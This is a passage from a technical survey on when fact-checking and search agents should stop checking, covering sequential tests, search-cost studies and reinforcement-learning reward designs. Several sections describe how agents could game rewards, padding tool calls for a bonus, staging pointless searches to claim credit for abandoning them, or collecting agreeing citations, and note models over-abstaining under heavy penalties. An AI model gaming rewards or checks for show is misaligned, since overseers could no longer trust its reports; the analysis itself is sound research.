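After each check of a claim, an agent has to decide whether to run another. Its stopping rule is the condition under which it stops checking and answers, abstains or reports doubt. The simplest rule is a fixed number of searches per claim.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) describes the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed for quality control in factories. The test lets an inspector stop testing items from a batch as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way. This is better than testing a fixed number of items from every batch, because an inspector who does that keeps testing even when the first few items make the answer obvious.

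For a retrieved claim, the test compares how well two hypotheses, that the claim is false and that it is true, predict the results so far. After $n$ checks with results $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid \text{claim is false})}{P(x_i \mid \text{claim is true})}$$

The agent rejects the claim if $\Lambda_n$ rises above an upper threshold $A$, accepts it if $\Lambda_n$ falls below a lower threshold $B$, and otherwise runs another check. The thresholds are

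$$A = \frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B = \frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of true claims the agent is willing to reject and $\beta$ is the share of false claims it is willing to accept. *ConSol* (2025), which applies the test to repeated answers from a language model, works through the case where $\alpha$ is 5% and $\beta$ is 10%. The thresholds are then 18 and about 0.105.

Suppose each check flags 60% of false claims and 20% of true ones. A flag multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.2, or 3, and a pass multiplies it by 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. One claim might go like this:

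| Check | Result | Likelihood ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | 0.50 | Continue |
| 2 | Flag | 1.50 | Continue |
| 3 | Pass | 0.75 | Continue |
| 4 | Pass | 0.38 | Continue |
| 5 | Pass | 0.19 | Continue |
| 6 | Pass | 0.09 | Accept |

Three flags in a row would have been enough to reject the claim, and four passes in a row to accept it. The test takes roughly eight of these checks on average, whereas a test with a fixed number would need 13 to keep both error rates within the same limits. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses the test to detect whether an agent's success rate has dropped from 90% to 80%. A fixed test needs about 109 trials, while the sequential test averages about 52 if the rate hasn't changed and 34 if it has dropped.

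The likelihood ratio leaves out how plausible the claim was to begin with. If 5% of doses are wrong, the odds that a dose is wrong start at 1 to 19. A ratio of 18 raises them to 18 to 19, so the agent would reject a dose that is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong. An agent that has an estimate of $p$ should therefore multiply the ratio by the starting odds and decide from the result.

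### How stakes move the thresholds

Higher stakes are a reason to choose a lower $\beta$. If the agent lowers it from 10% to 1%, $B$ falls from 0.105 to 0.0105, and the agent needs seven passes in a row, instead of four, to accept the claim. The upper threshold rises only from 18 to 19.8, so three flags are still enough to reject it. If leaving out a true claim would do the most damage, the agent should lower $\alpha$ instead. If it lowers $\alpha$ to 0.5%, it needs five flags in a row to reject the claim, but still only four passes to accept it. *TRACE* (2026), a proposed scheme for recording an agent's reasoning, also sets the thresholds according to how much damage each error would do.

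The test assumes that the results are independent of each other, given whether the claim is true. Copied sources violate this assumption. In the extreme case, every later page is a copy of the first, so every later check repeats the first result. The agent would then accept 40% of false claims and reject 20% of true ones, although it had set its thresholds for 10% and 5%. It would also have run three or four checks to get only the information the first one gave.

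Another problem is that the test ends only when the evidence favours one side. If no available page bears on a claim, as with the twenty-year safety of a three-year-old medicine, every result is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio stays at 1 and the agent searches forever. A practical rule therefore needs a third way to stop. *TRACE* also lets the agent stop when it cannot get missing evidence, or when further discussion only repeats old arguments. The agent should then report what is missing and what evidence would most reduce the uncertainty, which is much more useful to a doctor than "unknown".

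### Answer now or search again

Most fact-checking systems don't calculate likelihood ratios, because nobody has measured how often each kind of search result appears for true and false claims. Instead, they let the model decide when it has enough information. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, in which the model gives a verdict if it is confident enough and otherwise searches again. The model starts with no evidence, so it can judge a familiar claim from memory without searching. If it reaches the maximum number of searches, it has to give a verdict based on what it has found.

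The model in FIRE often repeated its queries, even when prompted to look for something new. FIRE therefore ends the search when two consecutive queries or results are nearly the same. This cut the search cost for a development set of 631 claims from $0.44 to $0.29 with no loss of accuracy.

On 559 other claims, FIRE with GPT-4o-mini spent $0.34 on model calls and searches. SAFE, a system that always runs a set number of searches, spent $3.36 with the same model. On average, FIRE cut model costs by a factor of 7.6 and search costs by a factor of 16.5 compared with the older systems tested. Overall accuracy was similar, but on one of the three test sets, FIRE caught 59% of the false claims while SAFE caught 79%. On the other two sets, they caught about the same share.

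Xie, Xing and colleagues also tried forcing the model to search at least once, and concluded that this nearly doubled search costs without improving performance. On the development set, however, forced search caught 78% of false claims instead of 74%, and wrongly flagged 19% of true ones instead of 16%. If 5% of claims are false, forcing a search is worthwhile when relying on a false claim is more than about 14 times as bad as dropping a true one, ignoring the cost of the search. The difference is small enough to be chance, but an agent that checks doses should probably not give up the forced search on this evidence.

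A model's confidence is also a risky reason to stop checking. FIRE traces 16 of its 135 errors to wrong facts in the model's memory. The answer format even affected how often GPT-4o-mini searched. In one test set, it judged most claims without a search when it could write out its reasoning, but usually searched at least once when it couldn't. These results are from 2024 models, and newer models' confidence may be more reliable.

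### More reasoning about the same evidence

Sometimes the agent already has the evidence and misreads it. *Think Right, Not More* (Chungkham, V et al., 2025) gives the example of a claim that money sent home by Kenyans abroad passed 400 billion shillings in 2021. One source confirmed the figure and another gave the equivalent in US dollars, but the model treated the sources as conflicting. This kind of drift away from correct reasoning occurred in about 34% of a sample of 100 claims about numbers.

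Their remedy is to have the model reason through the claim ten times and let a second, trained model choose the best attempt. Doing this for every claim is wasteful, so the system first predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is complex, and makes only one attempt if it is simple. With Llama 3.1 8B, this selective approach raised the average F1 across three verdicts from 44.8 to 53.9, slightly better than making ten attempts at every claim (53.2) and 1.8 times as fast.

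A majority vote among the ten attempts scored only 46.2. The attempts come from one model reading the same three excerpts, so they tend to share mistakes. For one claim about an old party platform, nine of the ten attempts reached the wrong verdict, and the trained model picked the correct one. An agent that treated the attempts as independent evidence in Wald's test would have become very confident in the wrong verdict.

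*Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Fact Checking with Large Language Models* (Prakash, 2026), a master's thesis at Delft, describes a system that decides how many attempts to make as it checks a claim, instead of fixing the number in advance. A trained model scores the attempts as they arrive, and the system stops once the verdict looks stable. This cut the delay by 42.0% and the estimated cost by 43.7%, with performance comparable to making every attempt. A second method also predicts which attempts are worth scoring, which cut calls to the trained model by 44.5% on one set of claims and 53.7% on the other.

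A stable verdict only shows that more of the same reasoning is unlikely to change the result. If the excerpts are out of date, the verdict can be stable but wrong, so the agent needs another source.

### A controller that weighs another search against answering

An agent with a small budget also has to consider what its next search would use up. Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, built a controller that chooses among searching, splitting the question into parts, and answering. For each action $k$, it calculates roughly

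$$r(k) = \frac{\max\{0,\ u(k)\}}{d(k)}$$

where $d(k)$ reflects how much of the remaining budget the action would take. The utility $u(k)$ adds up signs of progress and the structure of the question, then subtracts a penalty that grows as the budget runs low. The agent stops when answering has the highest score, although fixed rules can block an answer that looks premature. The numbers come from hand-set weights, so they are a rough guide to the value of an action and can't be read as probabilities.

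Fang and colleagues tested the controller on questions that combine several facts, with a limit of one, two or three tool calls. With Qwen3-32B, it had the best F1 in seven of 16 combinations of question set and budget, and tied for best in two more. Removing the budget penalty reduced F1 the most, from 0.47 to 0.40 on one set and from 0.63 to 0.43 on another. Results were more mixed with a larger Qwen model. A bigger budget didn't always help. On one question set, F1 was 0.60 with two tool calls and 0.56 with three.

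After the search, the controller has a first answer and a revised one, and it has to decide whether to replace the first. It does so only if the case is on a list of safe ones and

$$G - \eta H \ge \tau$$

Here $G$ is the possible gain from the revision, $H$ is the risk of spoiling a correct answer, $\eta$ sets how heavily that risk counts, and $\tau$ is a minimum margin. In practice, the program applies fixed conditions. It corrects a "yes" that the evidence shows should be "no", or an answer of the wrong type, such as a place when the question asks for a person. It keeps the first answer if a comparison is unresolved or direct support is missing.

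This rule raised F1 on one set of questions by 0.02 to 0.05, depending on the budget, and added nothing on another. It can only correct the form of an answer, so it would not help a medical agent that had found the wrong label.

### Agents that recognise useless results and keep searching

When a search returns nothing relevant, the agent learns something about the source but little about whether the claim is true. Suppose a working search tool returns a useless result half the time and a broken one always does. Each useless result then doubles the odds that the tool is broken. If the chance that it is broken starts at 10%, five useless results in a row raise it to 78%. At some point the agent should stop using the tool.

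*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this. Each question came with its own collection of ten paragraphs, two of which held the facts needed to answer it. The agent could take up to eight actions, including answering. To simulate a failure, the researchers replaced a search result with a paragraph from an unrelated question. The source worked throughout in one condition and failed throughout in another. In three others it recovered after one, two or three failures, and in the last it began to fail at the third result. An agent would therefore do badly if it always gave up early or never gave up.

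After each result, the researchers asked the agent, in a copy of the conversation, whether that result had been useful. They used a copy so that the question could not change what the agent did. Every model whose judgments they recorded called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. Most also recognised useful paragraphs, though Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time.

The agents rarely stopped searching after judging results useless. After judging five results in a row useless, Qwen3-8B answered on one of 292 questions and the larger Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered on one of 284, although it got 114 of the 284 right when forced to answer at that point. Otherwise, the agents nearly always searched until they ran out of actions. The models' stated expectations didn't explain this well. Llama-3.1-8B reported at 595 points that answering now was the better choice,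 but it answered at only 32 of them.

### Telling evidence from a deadline

A high success rate doesn't show that an agent stops for good reasons, because an agent that always answers on its last action may score just as well. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared runs at the same step. Suppose two agents have each seen five results. The first judged all five useless, while the second judged the latest one useless but an earlier one useful. The contrast $\Delta$ is the probability of answering in the first situation minus the probability in the second.

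If the agent stops because of the deadline, the two probabilities are the same and $\Delta$ is zero. If it stops because of a long run of useless results, $\Delta$ is positive. A negative $\Delta$ means the agent answers more often when it has found something useful, which can be reasonable. In a separate analysis that allowed for this, each extra useless result still changed the three smaller models' chance of answering by only −0.02 to −0.01.

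The researchers then tried giving the agents more information. The table shows $\Delta$ for four open models and the success rate of each, averaged over the six conditions.

| What changed | $\Delta$, lowest to highest | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.11 to −0.02 | 19% | 26% | 45% | 51% |
| Prompt allows answers from memory | −0.32 to +0.01 | 21% | 27% | 42% | 52% |
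| Prompt also states the budget | −0.20 to 0.00 | 33% | 31% | 46% | 58% |
| Prompt says to stop after five useless results | −0.31 to +0.09 | 21% | 27% | 44% | 53% |
| Prompt also states the budget and a price per search | −0.19 to +0.09 | 33% | 32% | 46% | 58% |
| Agent sees its count of useless results | −0.24 to −0.14 | 36% | 27% | 43% | – |
| Program enforces the five-result rule | +0.33 to +0.37 | 24% | 33% | 47% | 57% |

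Qwen3-8B stopped too soon when it was allowed to answer from memory. When the source would have recovered after three failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions. Telling the smaller models their action budget mostly made them wait until the last action to answer. With the budget doubled to 16 actions, they waited until the sixteenth and searched a failing source about twice as many times, without getting more answers right. Writing the stopping rule into the prompt worked only partly, and only for two of the four models.

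In the last row, a program removes the search tools once the agent has judged five results in a row useless, so the agent has to answer. This guarantees a positive $\Delta$. The more interesting results are that success rose for all four models and that, for most of them, the usual stopping point stayed at the sixth action when the budget doubled. Success also rose for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 50% to 60%. The gains were larger, at 13 to 20 percentage points, on a test where the smaller models had to decide whether evidence supported or refuted a claim. Random guessing scores 50% on that test, so giving any answer scores much better on average than giving none.

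Some of the improvement came from forcing an answer. When the researchers gave the program random "useless" signals at the same overall rate, Qwen2.5-7B kept about three-quarters of its gain and Llama-3.1-8B kept about half. A program that only counted words shared with the question also worked about as well as the agent's judgments. An agent can also do well without using the evidence to decide when to stop. When the prompt stated a price per search, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question whatever the evidence, and its success rate was about five percentage points higher than with the enforced rule.

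Still, the enforced rule has an advantage when a builder doesn't know the budget in advance. It can also require little computation, because a program can often extract the judgment from the agent's reasoning. But the number five needs testing, because when the source recovered only after five failures, the rule made the agent give up just before the recovery, and success fell by 21 percentage points for Qwen3-8B.

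More capable systems had only some of these problems. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, to some extent, stopped based on the evidence without help, but it still ran out of actions on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B had the opposite problem and stopped too early. It answered from memory on 97% of questions with a failing source, but on 47% of questions where the source recovered after two failures, it answered before seeing a real result. An agent trained to search was no better at stopping based on the evidence, so training rewards need to cover the decision to stop too.

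These agents had to answer from memory when they stopped, which is sensible in a quiz where a wrong answer carries no extra penalty, but an agent checking a retrieved claim shouldn't do the same. A medical agent that has run out of useful results, for example, should try another source or report that it couldn't check the dose. *DRNOISE* showed agents stopping too early after finding a false answer, so a rule for abandoning bad sources won't fix every stopping problem.

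### Searching when there is no answer

When a question has no answer, the best time to stop is before the first search. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) collected 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions are about the future, rest on a false premise, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?", or leave out necessary details. A model should decline to answer these and answer the rest.

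Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. It also lowered the share of unanswerable questions that models correctly declined from 54.7% to 47.7%. The researchers measured the overall trade-off in tokens per correctness:

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,s_q\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

For each question $q$, the model writes $g_q$ tokens, reads $x_q$ tokens and runs $s_q$ searches. The weights reflect typical prices, so a model that writes 200 tokens, reads 2,000 and searches twice has a cost of 1,700. Correctly declining counts as a correct response.

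Search doubled the average cost per correct response, from 382 to 765. The increase was larger for GPT-4o-mini, from 176 to 828, and its accuracy implies that each additional correct response cost roughly 9,500. When the researchers let o4-mini make up to 19 searches, its accuracy on answerable questions levelled off at about seven searches, while its cost kept rising and it declined fewer of the unanswerable questions.

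Poor search results made agents search more. The cost per correct response was 3.6 times as high with a noisy collection of web pages as with an up-to-date Wikipedia. One reason may be that people rarely write pages saying that something is unknown. Only 13–22% of the documents retrieved for unanswerable questions suggested that there was no answer. Models correctly declined to answer about 90% of the time or more when all of the retrieved documents suggested this, but less than 20% of the time when all of them appeared to support an answer.

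Prompts that told the models they could decline, gave examples, or had them first judge whether a question was answerable raised correct refusals from an average of 50% to between 60% and 63%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two percentage points. Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may respond better.

Tokens per correctness is useful for comparing whole systems, but it would be a poor stopping rule for the medical agent. It doesn't account for the stakes, and it divides total tokens by total correct responses, while the decision to search again depends on what the next search would add.

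### Does more searching make reports less accurate?

*Cited but Not Verified* provides evidence against long searches. The study had two models write reports with citations, varying the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150, and used another model to assess whether each cited page supported the sentence citing it.

| Maximum tool calls | Supported, GPT-5.4 | Supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
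| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The links still worked, and at least 92% of the cited pages were on the right topic at every limit, but the agents' sentences matched those pages less and less often. The researchers suggest that the models had too much information to combine accurately. This fits the earlier finding that a searcher summarising all of a query's results together made far more errors than another system summarising one page at a time.

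The extra calls let the agents search and read more, but the experiment didn't vary how much they checked, so it doesn't show that checking is harmful. The agents didn't have to reopen a cited page and compare it with the finished sentence, so an agent could use all 150 calls to collect new claims without testing any of them.

Even the conclusion that more reading causes more errors is less certain than it appears from the table. The score is a share, so it can fall while the number of supported sentences rises. An agent with two calls might write ten cited sentences and get eight right, while one with 150 calls might write 100 and get 58 right. The second report would contain more errors but also far more correct information. The paper doesn't report how many citations each limit produced. Some samples may have been small, since the three scores for Claude Opus 4.6 at ten calls could have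 come from as few as 39 citations.

The scoring could also penalise longer reports. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every earlier uncited sentence in the passage. A report with more background or analysis between citations would therefore get more failures. The program also compares each sentence with one cited page at a time. If a sentence combines facts from two pages and cites both, it could fail on each, even though the pages together support it. A sentence also counts as unsupported if the page doesn't mention the fact, so the score doesn't measure how many sentences are false.

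These problems could explain part of GPT-5.4's fall from 79% to 17%, but probably not all of it. A better test would give agents the same pages to read and vary only how many finished sentences they had to compare with their sources. Another would fix the number of comparisons and vary how much they read.

Until someone runs those tests, a builder can set separate call limits for reading and checking. With 150 calls, for example, the agent might stop collecting new claims after 100 and use the other 50 to reopen the source pages for its most important sentences. It should compare each sentence with one page at a time, since reading many pages together is the most likely source of the errors.

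## Training an agent to choose how much to check

The simplest way to control an agent's effort is to write rules into its prompt. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering post from June 2025, describes rules for a product in which a lead agent plans the research and assigns parts to subagents. A simple fact-finding question gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison may get two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may get more than ten subagents. Anthropic added these rules because "agents struggle to judge appropriate effort for different tasks". Early versions of the product created 50 subagents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist.

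Such rules are easy to write and change, and they probably prevent the worst waste, although Anthropic gives no figures for their effect. But they leave most of the decisions to the model, including how to classify the question. They also depend on the question's complexity and ignore its stakes. "What is the maximum dose?" is simple fact-finding, so it gets at most ten calls, while a comparison of three board games could get 60. The limits also don't reserve any calls for checking. A builder can add a rule for each danger they foresee, such as always opening the official label when asked about a dose. Anthropic similarly added advice on source quality to the prompts after human testers noticed that its agents preferred content farms to academic papers.

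### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning is a way to teach the model decisions that nobody has written down. The model attempts the same question several times, and a program gives each attempt a number called the reward. Training then adjusts the model so that attempts like the better ones become more likely. In a common method called GRPO, an attempt with reward $R_i$ gets the score

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{sd}(R)}$$

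where the mean and standard deviation are taken over all the attempts at that question. The model becomes more likely to repeat attempts with positive scores and less likely to repeat those with negative ones. If every attempt earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from the question. Nobody has to label the right level of checking in advance, as Jenq and Shen did for BudgetVerify's router. The drawback is that the model learns whatever raises the reward, including things its designer never intended.

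Many search agents train with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that this reward taught an agent to search by habit. By the 50th training step it searched on nearly every question, and eventually about half of its searches came after it had enough evidence.

The obvious remedy is to subtract a small charge for each call. Suppose the charge is 0.05 and a check would raise accuracy by 2 percentage points. The check gains 0.02 on average and costs 0.05, so it loses 0.03, and the agent learns to skip it. Now suppose a wrong answer costs 10 instead of earning 0. Each error the check corrects is then worth 11, so the same check gains 0.22 before the charge and 0.17 after it. In general, if a check raises accuracy by $g$, a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ and a call costs $c$, the check changes the expected reward by

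$$g(1+\lambda) - c$$

With no penalty for errors, a check has to raise accuracy by more than 5 percentage points to be worth running. With a penalty of 10 for each error, half a point is enough. Deducting reward for each call is reasonable because searches take time and money, but it is a mistake to combine that deduction with a reward that treats a wrong dose and a wrong founding year alike.

GRPO can also exaggerate a small penalty for searching. Suppose four attempts all get the right answer, two with one search and two with two searches. Their rewards are 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into scores of +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same scores that two right and two wrong answers would get with no search penalty. On a question the model always gets right, training therefore discourages the extra search as strongly as it discourages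 a wrong answer on a question the model gets right half the time. If 97% of attempts are right, all eight attempts in a group will be right 78% of the time, and in those groups a check that prevents rare errors only lowers the reward. A larger penalty for errors can't help there because the group contains no errors. A variant called Dr. GRPO avoids the exaggeration by leaving out the division.

Tang and colleagues trained an agent with a fixed penalty for searching. It searched much less than an agent trained without the penalty, but it was less accurate, and its training collapsed around step 250.

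### Charging only for searches the agent didn't need

SAAS, the system Tang and colleagues built instead, estimates how much searching each question needs. For every training question, the model makes four attempts without search and four with it. If $N$ is the number of searches in an attempt and $N_{\min}$ is the fewest in any correct attempt with search available, the adjustment to the reward is

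$$\begin{cases} -0.05\,N & \text{if at least two attempts without search were right} \\ -0.05\,\max(0,\ N - N_{\min}) & \text{if none were right without search, but some were with it} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The adjustment applies only to fully correct answers, so the agent can't gain by giving a quick wrong one. It begins only after a first stage of training for accuracy alone. When Tang and colleagues skipped that stage, a small model's accuracy fell from 45.8% to 40.9%. SAAS repeats its estimate throughout training because the model's knowledge changes. In one run, the share of questions the model could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

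Across seven sets of questions, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 0.97 searches per question with SAAS, compared with 2.94 when trained for accuracy alone. Its accuracy fell from 50.2% to 48.7%. Two smaller models roughly halved their searches and lost less than a percentage point of accuracy. The 7-billion model saved about 130 searches for each additional wrong answer. If a search costs a cent, the operator saves $1.31 per additional error, which is worthwhile for trivia but far too little to justify a wrong answer about a drug dose.

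The formula has the same problem. Suppose an agent knows 95% of maximum doses from memory. Without searching, it scores 0.95 on average. If it searches once and is then always right, it scores 1 minus 0.05 for the search, which is also 0.95. The agent gains nothing by searching, although searching would prevent one wrong dose in twenty. If a wrong dose scored −10, answering from memory would average only 0.45, and the agent would learn to search.

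Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, also reduce the reward for unneeded calls, but compare each attempt with a record kept throughout training. If $n$ is the fewest calls that have ever produced a correct answer to the question and $m$ is the number in the current attempt, a correct answer gets a tool score of

$$e^{-0.75\,\max(0,\ m-n)}$$

and an incorrect one gets 0. The reward is half accuracy and half tool score. One call more than the record cuts the reward for a perfect answer from 1 to 0.74, a much steeper charge than in SAAS. If the model is already right more than 74% of the time, even a perfect extra check would lower its expected reward.

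The record can also come from a lucky guess. The model attempts each question 12 times in each of 10 passes through the training data, or 120 times in total. If it guessed right without searching in only one attempt in 50, the record would have a 91% chance of reaching zero by the end of training. After that, every search on the question counts as excess, even if the model needs it. SAAS is less exposed to this problem because it makes a new estimate from each group of attempts.

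LightSearcher made 39.6% fewer searches than ReSearch, an earlier agent, with similar accuracy. The penalty for searching explains only part of this result, because the system also gives the model written advice during training, based on comparisons of its good and bad attempts. On one set of questions, removing the penalty raised the average number of calls from 1.62 to 2.06 and F1 from 54.1 to 54.5, so the penalty cut calls by about a fifth with little loss in F1. Removing the advice instead lowered F1 to 50.2. On the hardest set of questions, the agent searched slightly less when its answer was wrong than when it was right, which may mean that it stopped searching too early.

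### Paying for effort or for evidence

Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, had the opposite worry. A search engine can miss the right page because the query uses a different name for the same thing, so they wanted their agent to keep trying. A correct answer earns up to 0.9, and tool calls add a bonus of

$$\min(0.005\,N,\ 0.15) \times R_{\text{acc}}$$

where $N$ is the number of calls and $R_{\text{acc}}$ is the reward for accuracy. The bonus is zero if the answer earns no credit, and it stops growing at 30 calls.

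With this reward, an agent that found the dose in three calls could earn another 0.12 by making 27 more and ignoring the results. The extra calls would check nothing, but a record of 30 calls might impress someone reviewing the agent's work. A separate penalty for repetition discourages the crudest padding, but the agent could avoid it by varying each query slightly. The extra 0.12 is small compared with the reward for a right answer. However, if all the attempts at a question are right, they may differ only in the number of calls, and dividing by the standard deviation would then give that small difference full weight.

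The trained 9-billion-parameter model beat the model it started from by 2 to 9 percentage points on all three benchmarks. Nong and colleagues also enlarged the agent's working memory and removed old search results from it. Their experiments tested only these two changes, so the gains can't be credited to the bonus. The final agent averaged 55 calls on test questions, well past the point where the bonus stops, so something else also led it to keep making calls.

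Counting calls is a poor way to measure checking, because a call can find nothing. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, instead pay for claims that the agent supports with citations. Their method, CaRR, breaks each training question into simple statements. Suppose the question is "In which city did someone found the company that makes the medicine with a 40 mg limit?" The statements would be that a certain medicine has that limit, that a certain company makes it, and that someone founded the company in a certain city. To get credit for a statement, the agent's response has to name the medicine, company or city it refers to, the cited pages have to support it, and it has to connect to the final answer through other supported statements. The reward is

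$$R = 0.7\,R_o + 0.3\,R_o\,\hat{R}_r$$

where $R_o$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. $\hat{R}_r$ is the share of statements with credit, divided by the highest share among the attempts at that question.

The training questions were hard and required many steps. An agent trained only for accuracy learned to answer from the last few clues in a question without verifying the others. On a sample of questions that all the agents completed, this training reduced the number of pages it cited from 3.8 to 3.5 and the number of statements it supported from 6.2 to 5.3, out of about 10. An agent trained with CaRR cited 4.3 pages and supported 6.6 statements. CaRR also improved accuracy. On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, the larger of two models scored 20.5% before reinforcement learning, 18.9% after training for accuracy alone, and 24.8% after training with CaRR.

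Performance depends heavily on the details of the reward. Without the test for connections, the agent learned to name things that fitted isolated statements but had nothing to do with its answer, and the smaller model's BrowseComp score fell from 17.5% to 15.1%. Rewarding supported statements even when the answer was wrong lowered the score to 13.3%. CaRR also counts at most 20 cited pages, since an agent could otherwise cite every page it had opened.

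CaRR still rewards support rather than truth, so an agent gets the same reward for citing a false page that agrees with its answer as for citing a true one. The program also pools the cited pages before checking the statements against them. An agent could therefore attach a citation to the wrong sentence without losing any reward, or decide on an answer first and then collect pages that agree with it.

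The next table shows how one more check affects the reward under each design when the agent already has the right answer. The third column gives the accuracy above which even a perfect extra check would lower the expected reward, assuming wrong answers get no partial credit.

| Reward | Effect of one extra check on a right answer | Check discouraged above | Behaviour it could wrongly encourage |
|---|---|---|---|
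| Accuracy alone | 0 | – | Searching by habit, or taking shortcuts |
| Flat charge of 0.05 | −0.05 | 95% | Guessing |
| Tang and colleagues | −0.05 | 95% | Trusting memory that is usually right |
| Lan and colleagues | −0.26 | 74% | Imitating a lucky attempt |
| Nong and colleagues | +0.0045, up to 30 calls | – | Padding |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0, or about +0.03 if it supports one more statement in ten | – | Collecting pages that agree |

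The reward in the first row, for accuracy alone, made Tang and colleagues' agent search more but Zhang and colleagues' agent search less. A likely reason is that the first agent answered fairly short questions with at most five searches each, while the second had long tasks and got no reward if it ran out of space. A builder therefore can't predict an agent's behaviour from the reward formula alone.

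In *MetaResearcher*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a reward that could encourage checks for show even more directly. It rewards the agent for admitting in its written reasoning that an earlier line of search was unproductive, or for changing its search strategy. These are good habits in a researcher, but an agent could earn the reward by starting with a pointless search and then saying it had abandoned that search. The reward also doesn't depend on the agent answering correctly, which CaRR's results suggest is risky.

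### Putting the cost of errors into training

None of these rewards penalizes some errors more than others, but Reinforced Hesitation, a method described in *Honesty over Accuracy*, could. It applies the scoring from the prompting experiments described earlier as a reward during training, so the model actually loses $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer and none for "I don't know".

Stating the penalty in the prompt had made little difference. The 11 frontier models tested typically abstained on less than 1% of questions, with error rates above 10%.

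The researchers then trained separate copies of a small model with different penalties. The first tests used puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. Without a penalty, about 15% of the answers were wrong. With a penalty of 1, fewer than 2% were wrong, and the model abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles but 10% of the easier ones. With a penalty of 10, the model at one point abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles. That rate later fell to about 10%, but the model still abstained on nearly all the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, it abstained on every puzzle and never recovered. A high penalty can apparently stop a model from making the attempts through which it would learn when it is right.

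A larger model trained on competition mathematics showed a smoother trade-off. The last two columns score each version on 100 questions, according to how much harm an error actually does.

| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score if an error costs 1 | Score if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 77 | −25 |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 81 | 25 |
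| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 60 | 35 |

A penalty of 1 almost halved the errors and lost only one right answer in a hundred. Raising the penalty from 0 to 10 lost about three right answers for each error it prevented, so it was worthwhile only if an error was at least three times as bad as a missing answer.

Ideally, a medical agent would be a single model that adjusted to the stakes of each question. To test this, the researchers trained a model with a penalty that varied from question to question and was stated in the prompt. The model abstained more at higher penalties, but its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained copies. A model trained with a constant penalty equal to the average did slightly better overall. The model trained with the varying penalty seems to have treated the variation mostly as noise.

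Until that improves, a builder could train two or three versions and send each claim to one of them according to the claim's stakes. A builder could also use the versions in sequence. The researchers asked the most cautious version first and moved to a less cautious one after each "I don't know", leaving out the version trained without a penalty. They got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong with an average of 1.5 queries. The version trained without a penalty gave about as many right answers but far more wrong ones.

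These models could only answer or abstain. An agent with search tools could instead treat "I don't know" as a signal to run a check. This would need its own test, because a model trained to abstain when it is unsure of its memory may still accept claims from a confidently worded web page without checking them.

### Why training needs misleading pages

An agent can learn that checking is useful only if checks sometimes improve its answers. Suppose 1% of training questions come with a misleading page that would fool the agent, and a check would correct 80% of the resulting errors. Checking then raises accuracy by 0.8 percentage points. With the original reward of 1 or 0 and a deduction of 0.05 per check, checking lowers the average reward by 0.042, so the agent learns to trust what it reads. Checking would be worthwhile only if misleading pages affected more than 6% of questions. With a penalty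 of 10 for errors, 0.6% would be enough. A trainer can therefore encourage checking by planting more false pages or by penalizing errors more heavily.

If too many of the training pages are planted with false claims, say half of them, the agent may keep expecting that rate and reject many true claims on the ordinary web. Training should therefore also include accurate pages that look suspicious, such as an accurate report of a trial with a surprising result, and the agent should lose points for leaving their claims out.

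Planted pages also let the trainer know which claims are false. The reward can then follow the earlier value formula quite closely, subtracting $L$ for each false claim in the briefing, $M$ for each true one the agent dropped, and a smallper-check penalty. An agent gains nothing from a check made for show, because it incurs the penalty without catching a false claim.

The stakes need to vary as well. If every training question has the same penalty, the agent has no reason to learn more than one level of caution. It would help to repeat the same claim with different stakes, such as a pharmacy's closing time for someone who is curious and for someone who needs an inhaler tonight. Otherwise the agent might learn to check only certain topics or alarming words, and miss a plainly worded claim that would be dangerous if wrong.

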